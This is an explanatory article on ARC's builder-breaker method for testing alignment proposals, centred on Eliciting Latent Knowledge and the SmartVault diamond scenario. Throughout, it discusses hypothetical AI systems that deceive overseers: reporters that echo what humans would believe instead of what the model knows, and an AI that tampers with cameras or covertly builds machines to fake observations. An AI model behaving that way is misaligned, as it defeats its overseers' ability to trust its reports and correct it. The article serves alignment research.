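# When builder-breaker alignment research counts a proposal as successful

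## What is builder-breaker research?

Builder-breaker research tests AI alignment proposals on paper. A builder proposes a method for training an AI system that will try to do what people want. A breaker then tells a failure story, which describes a way the world could be that would make the method produce a system that works against people. Often a single researcher plays both parts. If the players accept the story as plausible, it is a counterexample and the proposal is rejected, even if nobody thinks the story is likely. The proposal counts as successful only when no plausible failure story is left.

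The method comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that aims to align future machine learning systems with human interests. Paul Christiano introduced ARC in April 2021 as a new organisation for "intent alignment" research (*Announcing the alignment research center*). He had previously completed a PhD in statistical learning theory at Berkeley and run the language model alignment team at OpenAI. MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, lists him in its profile *Paul Christiano* as ARC's executive director and a technical advisor at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST. In a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, he defined intent alignment as an AI trying to do what you want it to do. An intent-aligned system can still make mistakes.

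Christiano wants a training method for which nobody can tell a plausible story that ends in egregious misalignment. He calls an AI egregiously misaligned if it strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct its behaviour. This is narrower than misalignment in general, so it excludes a chatbot that misreads a request.

A builder could do that easily by proposing to train nothing powerful, so the method also has to be competitive. ARC compares each proposal with an unaligned benchmark, the ordinary training method a developer would use if alignment were no concern. The aligned version can cost only slightly more and perform only slightly worse. Christiano's reason is that the further safe methods fall short of the benchmark, the stronger the pressure on everyone to abandon them and risk using unsafe ones.

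### The SmartVault

ARC's main worked example of the method is a problem about hidden knowledge, which *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced with a toy scenario. In it, a building called the SmartVault uses many sensors and actuators to protect a diamond from thieves. The owner can watch the room through a camera, but the machinery is too complicated for them to operate, so they leave that to an AI.

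The core of this AI is a predictor that takes the camera's observations so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People judge how good the forecast videos look, and another model learns to imitate their judgments. A search procedure then considers many action sequences and picks one whose forecast scores well with that model.

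The score is unreliable because it depends on the video. Some action sequences keep the diamond safe, but others let a thief replace it with a convincing fake or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after the real one is gone. Once plans are too complicated for people to follow step by step, the owner can judge them only by the forecast, which looks fine in all of these cases.

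More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues don't object to adding them. But they choose not to rely on cameras, partly because a sophisticated enough plan might defeat any given set of sensors, and partly because an owner who keeps adding sensors to guard the diamond from the vault's own AI is already in an arms race with it. People could also refuse to build such systems, but if the systems work very well, somebody will have a strong incentive to build one anyway.

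ARC is interested in a solution that uses information the predictor already has. To forecast correctly that a doctored camera will show a diamond, the predictor must have worked out that the camera would be doctored. In that sense it "knows" about the tampering, though its output doesn't reveal it. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report what it knows, including facts its overseers cannot check. In the SmartVault, this means adding a reporter, a second output attached to the predictor's internal computation, which answers questions in plain language. The owner could then ask whether the diamond is still on the pedestal and reject any plan for which the answer is no, without needing to understand how the trick worked.

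For ELK, competitiveness has a fairly exact meaning. Training the model with its reporter must take about as much computation as training the benchmark. The finished model must run in similar time and, when it isn't being asked questions, achieve a similar loss (the number that training is meant to reduce) on the original task. When it is asked a question, it must not give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than another. Christiano and colleagues admit that they have no formal definition of "knows", but they think the current counterexamples are so blatant that they don't need one yet.

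### One round of the game

The baseline strategy for ELK, which most people would try first, is to train the reporter on easy cases, because nobody can label the hard ones reliably. People let a weak AI operate the vault, so that they can follow its plans completely and any attempt at tampering is obvious, and they train the reporter on questions about those episodes. They then hope that it generalises and keeps answering honestly when they can no longer understand the plans. This hope has some basis, because the predictor already has to understand the situation, and putting that understanding into words might well be the most natural way for a reporter to answer.

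The breaker's reply uses a Bayes net, a diagram in which each node stands for a feature of the world and arrows show which features depend on which others, with probabilities attached. Once you fix the nodes you have observed, you can calculate how likely each value of the remaining nodes is. This calculation is called inference.

Christiano and colleagues number the moves of a round as follows, with the baseline strategy as their example.

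1. The builder proposes a training strategy: train on questions that people can answer with confidence.
2. The breaker proposes a test case in which it might fail: the predictor and the humans both make sense of the world by inference in a Bayes net, but not in the same one.
3. The builder describes the reporter that training ought to produce in that case: a direct translator, which carries the predictor's conclusions over into the humans' Bayes net.
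4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead: a human simulator, which works out what a human would conclude from the same video.
5. The builder may argue that the breaker's scenario is implausible, by pressing for details until an inconsistency shows, or by arguing that training would find the desired reporter after all.

If the builder wins the argument, play returns to move 2 and the breaker looks for another counterexample. If the breaker wins, play returns to move 1 and the builder needs a new strategy. (In practice the builder often gets to revise move 3 first, perhaps by borrowing an idea from the bad reporter.)

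The two reporters work differently inside. Suppose the predictor's net has a node for every point in space, recording what is there, while the human net has a single node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The direct translator searches the predictor's points for the diamond, checks which human category covers that location, and answers accordingly. The human simulator reasons from the first part of the video, the actions and the forecast video, as a person who had seen them would, and never uses the predictor's points.

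In simplified notation, let $v_1$ be the video so far, $a$ the actions, $\hat{v}_2$ the forecast video, and $z$ everything else the predictor has inferred about the situation. Let $h$ be the human node for the diamond's whereabouts. Then

$$\text{direct translator: } h = f(z), \qquad \text{human simulator: } P_{\text{human}}(h \mid v_1, a, \hat{v}_2).$$

Suppose someone steals the diamond and leaves no trace that a human could recognise in the actions or the video. The theft is still present in $z$, so the direct translator reports it. The human simulator does not use $z$ in its formula, so it will wrongly answer that the diamond is safe.

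On the training data, though, the human simulator and the direct translator both answer every question correctly. The humans chose episodes they could understand, so what a human would believe about them is true. The two reporters therefore get the same loss, and nothing in the data favours the direct translator. Assuming that the labels contain no errors makes the builder's task easier. If a labeller ever makes a mistake, the human simulator reproduces it and scores better than the direct translator, which gives the true answer.

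Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter training would find. They don't claim it would find the human simulator, but they consider the uncertainty reason enough to look either for an argument that the strategy won't fail or for another strategy. So the burden of proof is on the builder. An ordinary experimenter might be pleased if ninety-nine of a hundred trained reporters turned out honest, but in builder-breaker research, a coherent account of how one could turn out dishonest is enough to count the proposal as a failure.

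The builder can still use move 5 to object that no real neural network is a tidy Bayes net. The ELK report concedes this but keeps the counterexample, because Bayes nets are a plausible way of reasoning about some parts of the world some of the time, and a predictor that worked like this would be neither logically inconsistent nor physically impossible. A strategy meant to work in the worst case therefore has to work for such a predictor too.

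The breaker also has obligations, because a wrong answer counts against an ELK proposal only if the model understood the question, the answer was unambiguously wrong, and the model knew better. The stolen diamond is a good case because it meets all three conditions with little room for dispute. A predictor that can forecast what people will say about diamonds and rooms has what it needs to understand the question. A diamond that has been stolen and replaced with a fake is plainly not in the room, though the answer would be less clear if someone had replaced the diamond's atoms one by one over many years. The predictor also knew about the fake, since it took the swap into account to make a correct forecast.

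The baseline strategy fails this round. In later strategies, the builder tries either to collect data on which the two reporters would disagree, or to penalise the human simulator for how it computes its answers.

### Why the worst case

Rejecting a method because of one story of failure that may never come true is a harsh standard, and most engineering doesn't use it. ARC adopts it for two rather different reasons.

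One reason is the fear of running out of time. A method that works on AI of about human level might break down soon afterwards. For example, any approach that depends on people outsmarting the system could fail quickly once systems become superhuman in the areas that matter. The warning signs might be hard to study or might not appear until the danger was close, and if AI progress were fast, researchers would have little time to invent a replacement. Christiano and colleagues would therefore like methods that work no matter how far developers scale up their models or what those models learn.

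The other reason is convenience, since a researcher with pen and paper can work through many strategies in the time it takes to code one and run the experiment. The examples can be very simple, because a method that has to work everywhere must also work in simple cases, which are much easier to reason about. Researchers can also use paper tests to study behaviour that current models are too weak to show in experiments, which was a large part of the appeal in 2021. Christiano and colleagues even suggest that a method for the worst case, if one exists, might be easier to find than one that merely works in practice, because the stricter goal narrows the search so much.

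These reasons support each other less than they might seem to. The fear of running out of time justifies caution about methods that have only worked so far. It doesn't show that two people reasoning about a Bayes net will reach the right verdict, and a quick test is useful only if its verdicts are mostly right. In its summary of the method, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) concedes one way the verdicts can be wrong, which is that the approach "may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic ML models". A builder whose proposal relied on some regularity of real networks would lose to a breaker who imagined a network without it.

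Christiano and colleagues were also writing for machine learning researchers who distrust alignment theory because it has no good feedback loop, and they say they share much of that distrust. To address it, they ask players to use only strategies and counterexamples they believe they could make precise on demand, much as a mathematician leaves a proof informal, expecting that someone could formalise it. If a player tries to make a vague counterexample precise and can't, they treat that as a failure to learn from. A strategy that survived the game would be ready for people to start testing in experiments, which they don't intend the game to replace.

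### The 2015 precursor

The general idea is older than ARC. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues relate their method to *Methodology of foreseeable difficulties*, a short 2015 page by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on the explanatory website Arbital. Yudkowsky argues that an AI may behave well until it passes some threshold of ability and then behave worse. In some cases it will not have formed any bad intention beforehand, so even a perfect view of its earlier thoughts would not reveal the problem. Researchers therefore have to foresee such problems by analysis, because observation will not reveal them in time.

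Yudkowsky left the page unfinished, with a note to pick three examples where the examples should be. It has no builder, no rounds, and no rule for deciding when an answer to a difficulty is good enough. Yudkowsky does anticipate a complaint that also applies to ARC's game, that the programme is too pessimistic, or is cut off from reality and bound to produce bad ideas. He mostly replies that people who expect alignment to be easy are on record as far too optimistic. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the worry about being cut off from reality.

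Christiano and colleagues claim three differences. They care more about the day-to-day process of producing research than about the philosophy behind it, and want the game to serve the purpose that proofs serve in theoretical fields and experiments serve in empirical ones. They don't claim that their method is necessary for aligning powerful AI. And they are more willing to accept "weird" counterexamples, which seem plausible but unlikely. In ARC's game, the builder therefore has to answer the breaker's story even if neither player expects it to come true.

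## What does the method count as success?

Christiano and ARC have worded the condition for success in three ways:

- In 2021 Christiano described his goal as a competitive training method for which "we can't tell any plausible story" about how it leads to egregious misalignment.
- In the main text of the ELK report, Christiano and colleagues look for a training strategy to which they can't think of any counterexample, "despite trying hard". They also describe this outcome as a solution that "appears to work on paper".
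- In an appendix to the same report, they call a solution successful if the trained model has the properties listed earlier: a running time and loss close to the benchmark's, and no answers that it unambiguously "knows" are worse than others.

Christiano's goal and the main text of the ELK report both contain an exhaustion rule, a stopping rule under which the search for failure stories ends and the proposal counts as successful once nobody can find another plausible one. The appendix instead concerns properties that a model either has or lacks, however hard anyone has looked for a problem.

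### Facts about models and facts about searchers

A little notation makes the gap easier to see. Let $W$ be the set of plausible situations, including the different ways a predictor might work inside. Write $G(p, w)$ if training with proposal $p$ in situation $w$ produces a model with the properties in the appendix. A proposal that really works in the worst case satisfies

$$G(p, w) \text{ for every } w \in W.$$

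Nobody can check every $w$. What the players have is $F_t(p)$, the set of failure stories against $p$ that they have thought of by time $t$ and accept as plausible. The exhaustion rule counts $p$ as successful when

$$F_t(p) = \varnothing \text{ after a hard search.}$$

If $p$ works in every plausible situation and the players judge stories correctly, $F_t(p)$ stays empty. But it is also empty if fatal situations exist and nobody has thought of one. Someone who had never heard of the human simulator could have examined the baseline strategy carefully and passed it, then rejected the same strategy after learning about the simulator.

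A later failure story can therefore overturn a success, and neither version of the exhaustion rule sets a deadline for new stories. A rejection can also be overturned if the failure story behind it turns out to be impossible. For example, Christiano considered imitative generalization, which searches for a model of the world that people can understand and that also lets them predict the data well. In his failure story, the AI learns to simulate the world from the atoms up and reads the camera data off the simulation, without ever working out how atoms make up the things people care about. He then noticed that this was impossible as he had told it, because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that contains the computer itself. That removed the objection until he revised the story. The AI could instead reason roughly about some parts of the world while still using concepts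 that are lower-level than human ones, or simply alien, which would cause the same problem. Christiano decided that the revised story could probably happen, and returned to improving or replacing the proposal.

### The terms of the search

In these rules, "we" means whoever is playing. For the ELK report, that was mainly the three people who wrote it, and they were attacking their own ideas. The same rule would be harder to satisfy against a more inventive breaker.

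Christiano and colleagues don't say how hard it must be to find a plausible failure story before a proposal counts as successful. Christiano comes closest to giving a figure when he says that, at best, a proposal will have some convincing arguments behind it and people will have spent some years trying and failing to find such a story, but he doesn't say how many people or how many years.

The proposal also has to be precise. A vague plan can be hard to attack just because it has few details, so when Christiano can't break a whole class of algorithms, he fills in details to get a more concrete version, which is usually easier to break. The best outcome is a precise algorithm with no failure story. When Christiano and colleagues use the method, the breaker likewise starts by trying to defeat every strategy based on an idea, and the builder adds details only if the breaker is struggling.

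Christiano considers a story plausible if he sees no contradiction between its events and anything he knows about the real world. He expects concrete stories to feel a bit strange and doesn't reject them for that. Many people who hear this tell him that his task is impossible because any algorithm must go wrong under some conditions.

If every algorithm looks doomed, Christiano goes back over the failure stories in more detail and may assume something about the world that rules some of them out. For example, he may assume that it is relatively easy for an AI to keep people safe and fairly happy while it gathers influence and keeps its options open. Whether a proposal succeeds therefore depends on the assumptions, and two groups with different assumptions could disagree about the same proposal. Christiano and colleagues also make smaller exclusions. They ignore a reporter that answers correctly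 unless the year is 2022, when it says "banana", because they think realistic regularization (pressure during training against needlessly odd or complicated solutions) would get rid of it.

Christiano also rules out a proposal if he can tell a story in which it is too expensive to be competitive, even if the resulting AI would be perfectly honest. For ELK, the extra computation needed for honesty would ideally also grow more slowly than the computation needed to train the benchmark, so that it makes up a smaller share of the total as models get bigger.

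### What the breaker has to show

The stolen diamond case met all three conditions for a counterexample to an ELK proposal: the model understood the question, gave an unambiguously wrong answer and knew better. Christiano and colleagues also describe what would usually support each claim in other cases. A model understands the question well enough if it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean. An unambiguous error usually concerns a central example of something concrete. A model most likely knows better when it correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event while denying that the event happened.

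Knowledge is the hardest of these to pin down, so they add a longer list of signs that a model knew better. Suppose a plan lets a thief into the SmartVault, and the thief makes the camera replay old footage. The predictor correctly forecasts a video of an undisturbed diamond, but the reporter says that nobody has touched the camera. Their criteria would apply roughly as follows:

- Whether someone tampered with the camera is a plain fact about the world, and people broadly understand its effects.
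- "Yes" and "no" are very different answers to the question.
- The model knows how people talk about cameras and tampering, and would answer correctly in cases where people could find out the truth.
- The tampering matters for the original task, because the right forecast depends on it.
- Some feature of the model's computation tracks the tampering, and the model gets a lower loss because of it.
- The forecast does much better in the real world than it would if the reporter's answer were true, since an untouched camera would have shown the theft.

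If a case clearly meets all of these, they treat it as compelling evidence against the proposal. They don't claim that the list defines knowledge, and the builder can still argue that the model didn't really know. They don't expect a formal definition before someone solves the problem, and until then "the ultimate arbiter is human judgment".

They also use examples to show what they mean by an unambiguous error. Suppose an AI describes the world in terms of constantly changing physical fields, and someone asks whether a chair is the same one they were sitting on a minute ago. For an ordinary chair, the AI should say yes. If someone has secretly swapped it for a lookalike, the AI would be plainly wrong to say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it, even if the swap relied on physics that no human understands. But suppose people thought miasma caused flu while the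 AI knew about viruses. A question about miasma wouldn't give the breaker a convincing counterexample, because the human idea of miasma is too vague to determine the right answer.

The model's explanations may also omit some causes that people don't know about. If Bob picks the number 7 because tiny machines in his brain nudged him towards it, "it was random" is an acceptable explanation, since people had no better one in mind. But if a machine has replaced Bob's memory and makes him say that Paris is the capital of France, saying that he remembers it from school is unambiguously wrong.

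These limits make the target easier to reach than never being wrong about anything. Christiano and colleagues imagine a strategy whose answers sometimes lead people to say it may have made a mistake, but never that it definitely failed. They would regard that as a very promising step, and think it may even be good enough to deploy AI safely. They reason that if the world is going well, nobody needs to settle borderline cases to tell whether people are safe, and that if it is unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong.

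### The burden of proof

Once the breaker has told a plausible story, the builder has to show that it is inconsistent or impossible. One ELK strategy shows how hard this can be. It uses AI assistants to help people do science faster, hoping that people will then understand the world as well as the predictor does and can label even the cleverest tampering. The breaker replies that gradient descent, which trains a neural network through many small adjustments, may produce some kinds of knowledge with far fewer resources than science needs. For example, a model that predicts how proteins fold might cost much less to train than one that can also break down and explain the folding. The strategy would then exceed the cost limit.

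Christiano and colleagues say that this looks at least plausible, but they don't show that it is true. A builder could defeat it, they say, with a good argument that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can. But they don't see how the builder would make that argument, or how the builder would refute a breaker who simply answered "no" whenever asked whether people could learn some fact by a given method.

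The breaker seems to have a lot of power, because they can reject a proposal without naming a fact that science can't reach with reasonable resources, while the builder needs a general argument that no such fact exists. If the breaker's simplified picture leaves out an important feature of how people learn, the builder can demand a new test case that includes it. But asking for more detail won't reveal a contradiction if the breaker's denials are consistent.

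Christiano applies the same standard in the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, which responds to suggestions that weren't in the ELK report. One suggestion was to train a model to predict what many hypothetical sensors would show, and give people those readings so they had a better chance of noticing tampering. In Christiano's counterexample, the AI has covertly built tiny machines that take apart the objects in the room and replace them with fakes. If someone broke an egg, the machines would simulate the sound of cracking and quickly make a yolk. He points out that this is a problem only if the AI's overseer can't notice anything suspicious about the actions that build the machines, but it is up to the builder to rule this out. Christiano claims only that such failures are possible. He thinks it would also be interesting to look for the most probable failures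 and estimate their likelihood, but he doesn't try to do that here.

In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski describes a version of the game that does use probabilities. The builder argues that a plan is probably safe and states the assumptions behind the argument. The breaker can challenge an assumption with a plausible counterexample, or look for a case that fits all the assumptions and still ends badly. If the builder thinks a counterexample is too unlikely to matter, they have to add an explicit assumption to rule it out. An improbable counterexample can still weaken the builder's argument, because it may suggest many similar ones that together are too likely to dismiss.

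In Demski's version, a proposal that passes comes with an argument and a list of the assumptions the argument depends on, so people can ask how many of them could be wrong. He suggests measuring this with a "safety margin", the number of confident assumptions that can fail before the case for safety does. If there are three assumptions and three arguments, each relying on a different pair, the margin is one, because any single assumption can fail and one argument will still hold. A single argument that needs all its assumptions has a margin of zero. Demski warns that people could easily inflate the number by accepting weak arguments. Still, the exhaustion rule has no equivalent measure, because not finding a failure story doesn't show which assumptions the proposal depends on.

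### Winning by finding a hard case

The search can also succeed without producing a working proposal. If Christiano has failure stories for every algorithm and can't think of a new one, he tries to combine the stories into a general account of why alignment could turn out to be impossible. He calls this a second "victory condition". For ELK, Christiano and colleagues describe this condition as a test case that defeats every algorithm they can think of and undermines their intuition that ELK ought to be possible.

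A hard case like this would be useful because it would show what is causing the trouble, and perhaps which extra assumptions about the world any working approach would need. Christiano expects to find either an algorithm or a hard case partly because, in his experience with theoretical computer science and mathematics, people surprisingly often solve a problem or get a clear picture of why they can't. Even for P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, researchers have found results about why it is so hard to settle. In 2021 he put the chance of finding an alignment strategy that looks like it works, meaning that nobody can tell a plausible story of how it fails, at 25–50%.

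This kind of victory also depends on the searchers. A test case that defeats every known algorithm may not defeat the next one, so it doesn't prove impossibility. A string of rejected proposals isn't enough for a victory either, because each might fail for its own reason without revealing a common obstacle. ELK was roughly in that position in December 2021. Christiano and colleagues said that none of the approaches they had explored worked in the worst case, but they didn't think anyone had found a counterexample that cleanly captured a fundamental difficulty, and they weren't sure there was one. They had first thought that the core of the problem was finding any loss function that favors the direct translator over the human simulator. By the time of the report, several of their techniques seemed to handle the simplest version of that problem.

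So players can be stuck without having won, and neither victory condition specifies when to give up. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) judged its early-2022 prize contest by a separate standard. According to its *ELK prize results*, it awarded prizes to 32 of 197 proposals. ARC has since moved on to more concrete technical problems, described in its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*.

### What a pass allows

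If a precise algorithm survives the search for counterexamples, Christiano's next step is to implement it and see how it works in practice. ELK may need more rounds of work on paper first. If a strategy could handle the Bayes net and the other simple test cases, Christiano and colleagues would want to consider messier systems that combine many kinds of reasoning, and they expect that work to involve experiments eventually.

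Christiano doesn't expect a proof of safety at any stage. He thinks experiments could still reveal unanticipated failures or, more likely, small mismatches between theory and reality that researchers would have to examine for a hidden failure. Parts of the argument may also depend on quantities that nobody can work out on paper. For example, the theory might establish that aligned training costs more by a bounded factor without determining whether that factor is 1.01 or 101, which matters a great deal. Or the scheme might rely on models finding some task easy enough, such as modelling certain human preferences. Christiano thinks that claim would be unusually easy to test, since if today's models can do a task, future ones probably can too.

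Even a correct scheme would need a lot of code, debugging and data. Christiano expects the applied work to cost orders of magnitude more than the theory, even if the theory produces a really good algorithm. He also thinks there is a good chance, perhaps 50%, that no big theoretical insights are coming and only empirical work will matter. For both reasons, he wants experiments to go on alongside the theory without waiting for a proposal to pass.

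A counterexample also doesn't stop people from using a rejected idea if they have nothing better. Christiano and colleagues describe a plan for being given a powerful AI with far too little time to prepare, and it relies on many of the methods that fail in the worst case. They would train a variety of reporters with different data and different kinds of regularization, and treat an action as problematic if any of them reported tampering. They argue that a reporter that does well in training and then fails is most likely copying human judgments, so if one reporter raises an alarm that a human wouldn't have raised, people should listen to it even when the others disagree. This stops working if anyone trains the reporters to sound alarming or to disagree for the sake of variety. They thought such a plan could plausibly work in straightforward cases but would almost certainly fail for models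 large enough to run their own learned optimization internally.

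## How does a proposal get ruled out?

After the baseline strategy fails, Christiano and colleagues play eight more rounds. In three, the builder changes the training data, and in the other five, the builder penalises the reporter for how it computes its answers. The new strategy usually beats the last counterexample, but the breaker then adds a feature to the test case, such as a fact that no human understands or a predictor with far more nodes, and the strategy fails on the new case. These features matter enough that the Alignment Research Center grouped the entries to its ELK contest by counterexample when it later presented them.

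### Changing the training data

In the baseline round, the human simulator did well because all the labels came from people who had only watched the video. The builder first tries to fix this by getting labels from someone who knows more. A trusted person operates the vault by hand, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the episode.

A reporter that copies the observer fails when the operator tampers with the camera in a way the observer doesn't think of. Suppose a human could think of a hundred software vulnerabilities in the camera. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and builds a plan around number 9. An equally clever observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, sees no sign that anyone has used them, and concludes that the camera is fine. The operator labels the episode as tampering, so a reporter that simulates the observer gives the wrong answer.

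The breaker responds with a more thorough simulator. The observer could still understand the operator's trick if the operator explained it, so the new bad reporter reasons in the human Bayes net but checks all hundred vulnerabilities. Perfect inference would take far too much computation, so the breaker claims only that the reporter does the best inference it can. The predictor must have spotted the trick to forecast that the video would look normal, and the breaker argues that the reporter would then spot it too. If the predictor misses the trick, the direct translator also answers wrongly. Either way, no training example favours the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues admit that this argument skips some subtleties, which come up again when the builder penalises computation time.

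The two reporters differ once the vault's AI knows more than people do. The AI might corrupt the camera's memory by exploiting a fact about transistors, under conditions that look harmless to anyone who doesn't know the physics. The human Bayes net doesn't include this fact, so even a very thorough search of it finds no tampering. A human operator could have found such a plan only by luck, and would have been as surprised by the result as the observer.

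The builder then turns to AI assistants that speed up science. An operator who has learned new physics can devise attacks that the original human Bayes net can't represent, and a simulator that uses only that net will mislabel them. The assistants might also be misaligned. Debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling are proposals for avoiding this. Roughly, they train AI only on tasks that people can repeatedly split until each piece is small enough for a human to judge directly. These methods have many open problems, but Christiano and colleagues assume that the methods work and that the assistants report their findings honestly.

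The breaker still rules out the proposal by objecting that science may take too many resources compared with gradient descent. The bad reporter now bases its answers on the best model of the world that people could develop with the resources available. People and their assistants find nothing wrong with these answers during training, but the reporter misses any tampering that relies on knowledge outside that model.

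*Surprised by ELK report's counterexample to Debate, IDA* objects that the report's only argument against debate and amplification is their cost, when a reader might expect an argument that they aren't robust. It adds that cost seems an odd worry in the SmartVault story. This is fair, since the round gives no reason to think the strategy would fail with an unlimited budget. But the choice was deliberate. Christiano had already looked for other obstacles to debate and amplification, and he thought the most severe difficulties were those that would remain even if both worked. Someone willing to spend much more to get honesty can accept the counterexample and still want to pursue debate.

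### Imitative generalization

If gradient descent is so much more efficient than science, perhaps people could use it to improve their own understanding. Christiano's proposal, imitative generalization, is based on this idea. Beth Barnes explains it in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*.

Her example is a set of labelled dog photos in which every husky is standing on snow. A neural network might learn that white pixels in the bottom half of a photo mean "husky", which fits the data perfectly and fails on a husky standing on grass. A person would find it much more believable that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. So the method searches for instructions $z$ that people find plausible and that would lead them to the right labels:

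$$z^* = \arg\max_z \left[\log P_{\text{human}}(z) + \sum_i \log P_{\text{human}}(y_i \mid x_i, z)\right]$$

Here $x_i$ is a photo and $y_i$ is its label. The first term measures how plausible people find the instructions, and the second measures how well people following them would label the photos. Models trained to imitate human judgments estimate both terms. People then use $z^*$ to label the new photos, including those with grass, and a final model learns from their labels. So people decide how to extend the old examples to the new ones, and the network only has to imitate them on the kind of photo it will see.

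Barnes calls this "more of a research proposal than an algorithm". The main difficulty is choosing a form for $z$ that can hold everything a network could learn and that people can still understand. Describing everything a vision model knows in words would take an extremely long text. A neural network with written annotations could hold more, but the annotations might be wrong. Someone could label the snow detector "husky detector" and the network would do just as well on the training photos. To catch the error, people would have to notice that the detector doesn't use the dog's ears, tail or coat.

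For ELK, $z$ is a change to the human Bayes net, and the data are the vault's videos. The builder hopes to find the best net possible within the benchmark's training budget, including knowledge that scientists couldn't have reached with the same resources. People would adopt this net, use it to operate the vault, and label the results. A reporter that relied on ordinary human science would get some of these labels wrong.

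The builder needs the new net to add facts about transistors while keeping its nodes for "diamond" and "robber" unchanged. The breaker's counterexample is an ontology mismatch, in which the net that predicts best has no nodes for diamonds or robbers. Or that net might keep the old nodes but change their meaning, which is worse if nobody notices. People could use such a net to predict the video but not know how to use it to tell whether the diamond was in the room.

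Christiano and colleagues don't think this leaves the builder completely stuck, because people could study the net once they had it. They compare this to aliens giving us the code for a simulation we live in. Humanity might have needed tens of thousands of years to work out the rules without the code, but perhaps only a few years to find itself in the running program. Once someone matched parts of the code to familiar objects, it might be obvious that the match was correct. But the builder has to describe how people would recognise the right match for any net the breaker proposes, and nobody has done that. Without such a description, the builder still has to search for a reporter using a limited set of labels, and might again get a human simulator.

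They call this special case of ELK "ontology identification". They think a clean mismatch, such as between atoms and solid objects, is unlikely, and worry much more about models whose reasoning people wouldn't recognise as using abstractions at all. They were unsure how much solving ontology identification would achieve, and said it could be 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of ELK.

### Penalising complexity

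The other five strategies look inside the reporter. Each adds a penalty $R$ to the loss:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{loss on questions} + \lambda R$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty $R$. When the labels contain no errors, the two reporters answer the labelled questions equally well, so training favours whichever has the smaller $R$. The builder has to find a penalty that is always smaller for the direct translator.

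Penalizing complexity looks like a promising way to favor a direct translator over a human simulator. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think the world works, including how everything in it is related, while the translator only has to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor.

The breaker replies by making the predictor bigger. The human simulator stays the same size because its size depends on the human Bayes net. The direct translator may have to grow because the predictor's concepts are now further from human ones. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the human simulator takes 1,000 units to describe, and the direct translator takes 200 plus 250 for each layer of abstraction it crosses.

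| Predictor reasons in terms of | Layers | Direct translator | Human simulator | Smaller penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid bodies | 1 | 450 | 1,000 | Direct translator |
| Molecules | 2 | 700 | 1,000 | Direct translator |
| Atoms | 3 | 950 | 1,000 | Direct translator |
| Fields | 4 | 1,200 | 1,000 | Human simulator |

With four layers, the penalty favours the wrong reporter. Raising $\lambda$ doesn't help, since it only makes training favour the human simulator more strongly.

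The builder could instead train a separate reporter for a single question, such as how many people are in the room. The direct translator would then need to cover only a few concepts, while the human simulator would still need most of its model. The translator might now take 50 invented units plus 100 per layer. It would stay smaller than the simulator through nine layers, but at ten it would take 1,050 units and be larger. Christiano and colleagues see no obvious upper limit on how complicated translation could become. They concede that the physics example isn't very realistic, and that it can't grow forever because the physical world has finite complexity. But they think other kinds of mismatch could have the same effect.

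Christiano and colleagues also work through a more precise case in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. The predictor tracks every cell. The humans in this world see only the total number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they think in terms of a few kinds of object that move, flicker or stay still. To find an object, the direct translator needs the object's exact pattern of cells, so the translator's size grows in proportion to the pattern. The human simulator needs only the rules for how objects behave, and Christiano and colleagues assume that these rules grow more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the direct translator is then more complex. It can also be slower, because it has to check every cell in a pattern. The result depends on the assumption about growth, so the builder can see which assumption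 to attack.

### Penalising computation time

A human simulator has to reason through the human Bayes net to answer even one question, while a direct translator might look up the answer. So the builder could penalise reporters that take longer to answer.

A bigger predictor is a problem here too. If it has $10^{13}$ nodes, the direct translator may have to process a great many of them. But this time the amount of computation the human simulator needs isn't fixed. It had to do the best inference it could to beat the human operator strategy, and that may take longer as the predictor becomes more capable. The direct translator can reuse inference the predictor has already done, which may save more computation as the predictor grows.

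The breaker therefore also assumes that the training questions don't need much difficult inference. Some inference problems are too hard to solve exactly, such as recovering the text of a well-encrypted message in a reasonable time. But the direct translator might fail on that message too, so it wouldn't distinguish the two reporters. The builder needs cases that are hard to work out from the video but easy for a reporter that can look up what happened. Direct translation also has to save more time for the complexity it adds than any other change to the human simulator would.

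Christiano and colleagues can't rule out a clever dataset that does this. They say this counterexample "offers much more hope" to the builder than the earlier ones, and they leave the idea open for further research. They would also accept a partial success, where the lowest-loss reporter used direct translation internally even if it didn't always answer honestly. They think the hardest part is finding any task for which direct translation is the best method.

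*Musings on the Speed Prior* is more pessimistic. It argues that the direct translator has to be worth its computation compared with every other possible way of producing the answers, not only the human simulator. If the time penalty is strong enough, the best reporter is a lookup table of memorised answers. To prevent that, the builder also needs a substantial preference for simplicity, but this can count against the direct translator, which can be complex when the predictor is large.

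### Penalising use of the final video

The predictor computes its forecast video last. The human simulator needs that video, but the direct translator can use facts that the predictor worked out earlier. The builder can therefore favor the direct translator by letting the reporter select which of the predictor's internal values to read and penalizing it for all the computation that produced them. The penalty must also cover the reporter's own computation, or the reporter could avoid it by repeating the predictor's work from the inputs alone.

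Suppose a robber hides a theft behind a fake screen, which rips after the robber has gone. The direct translator can report the theft as soon as the predictor has computed it, but the human simulator cannot do so until the predictor computes the rip, because the rip determines what people will believe.

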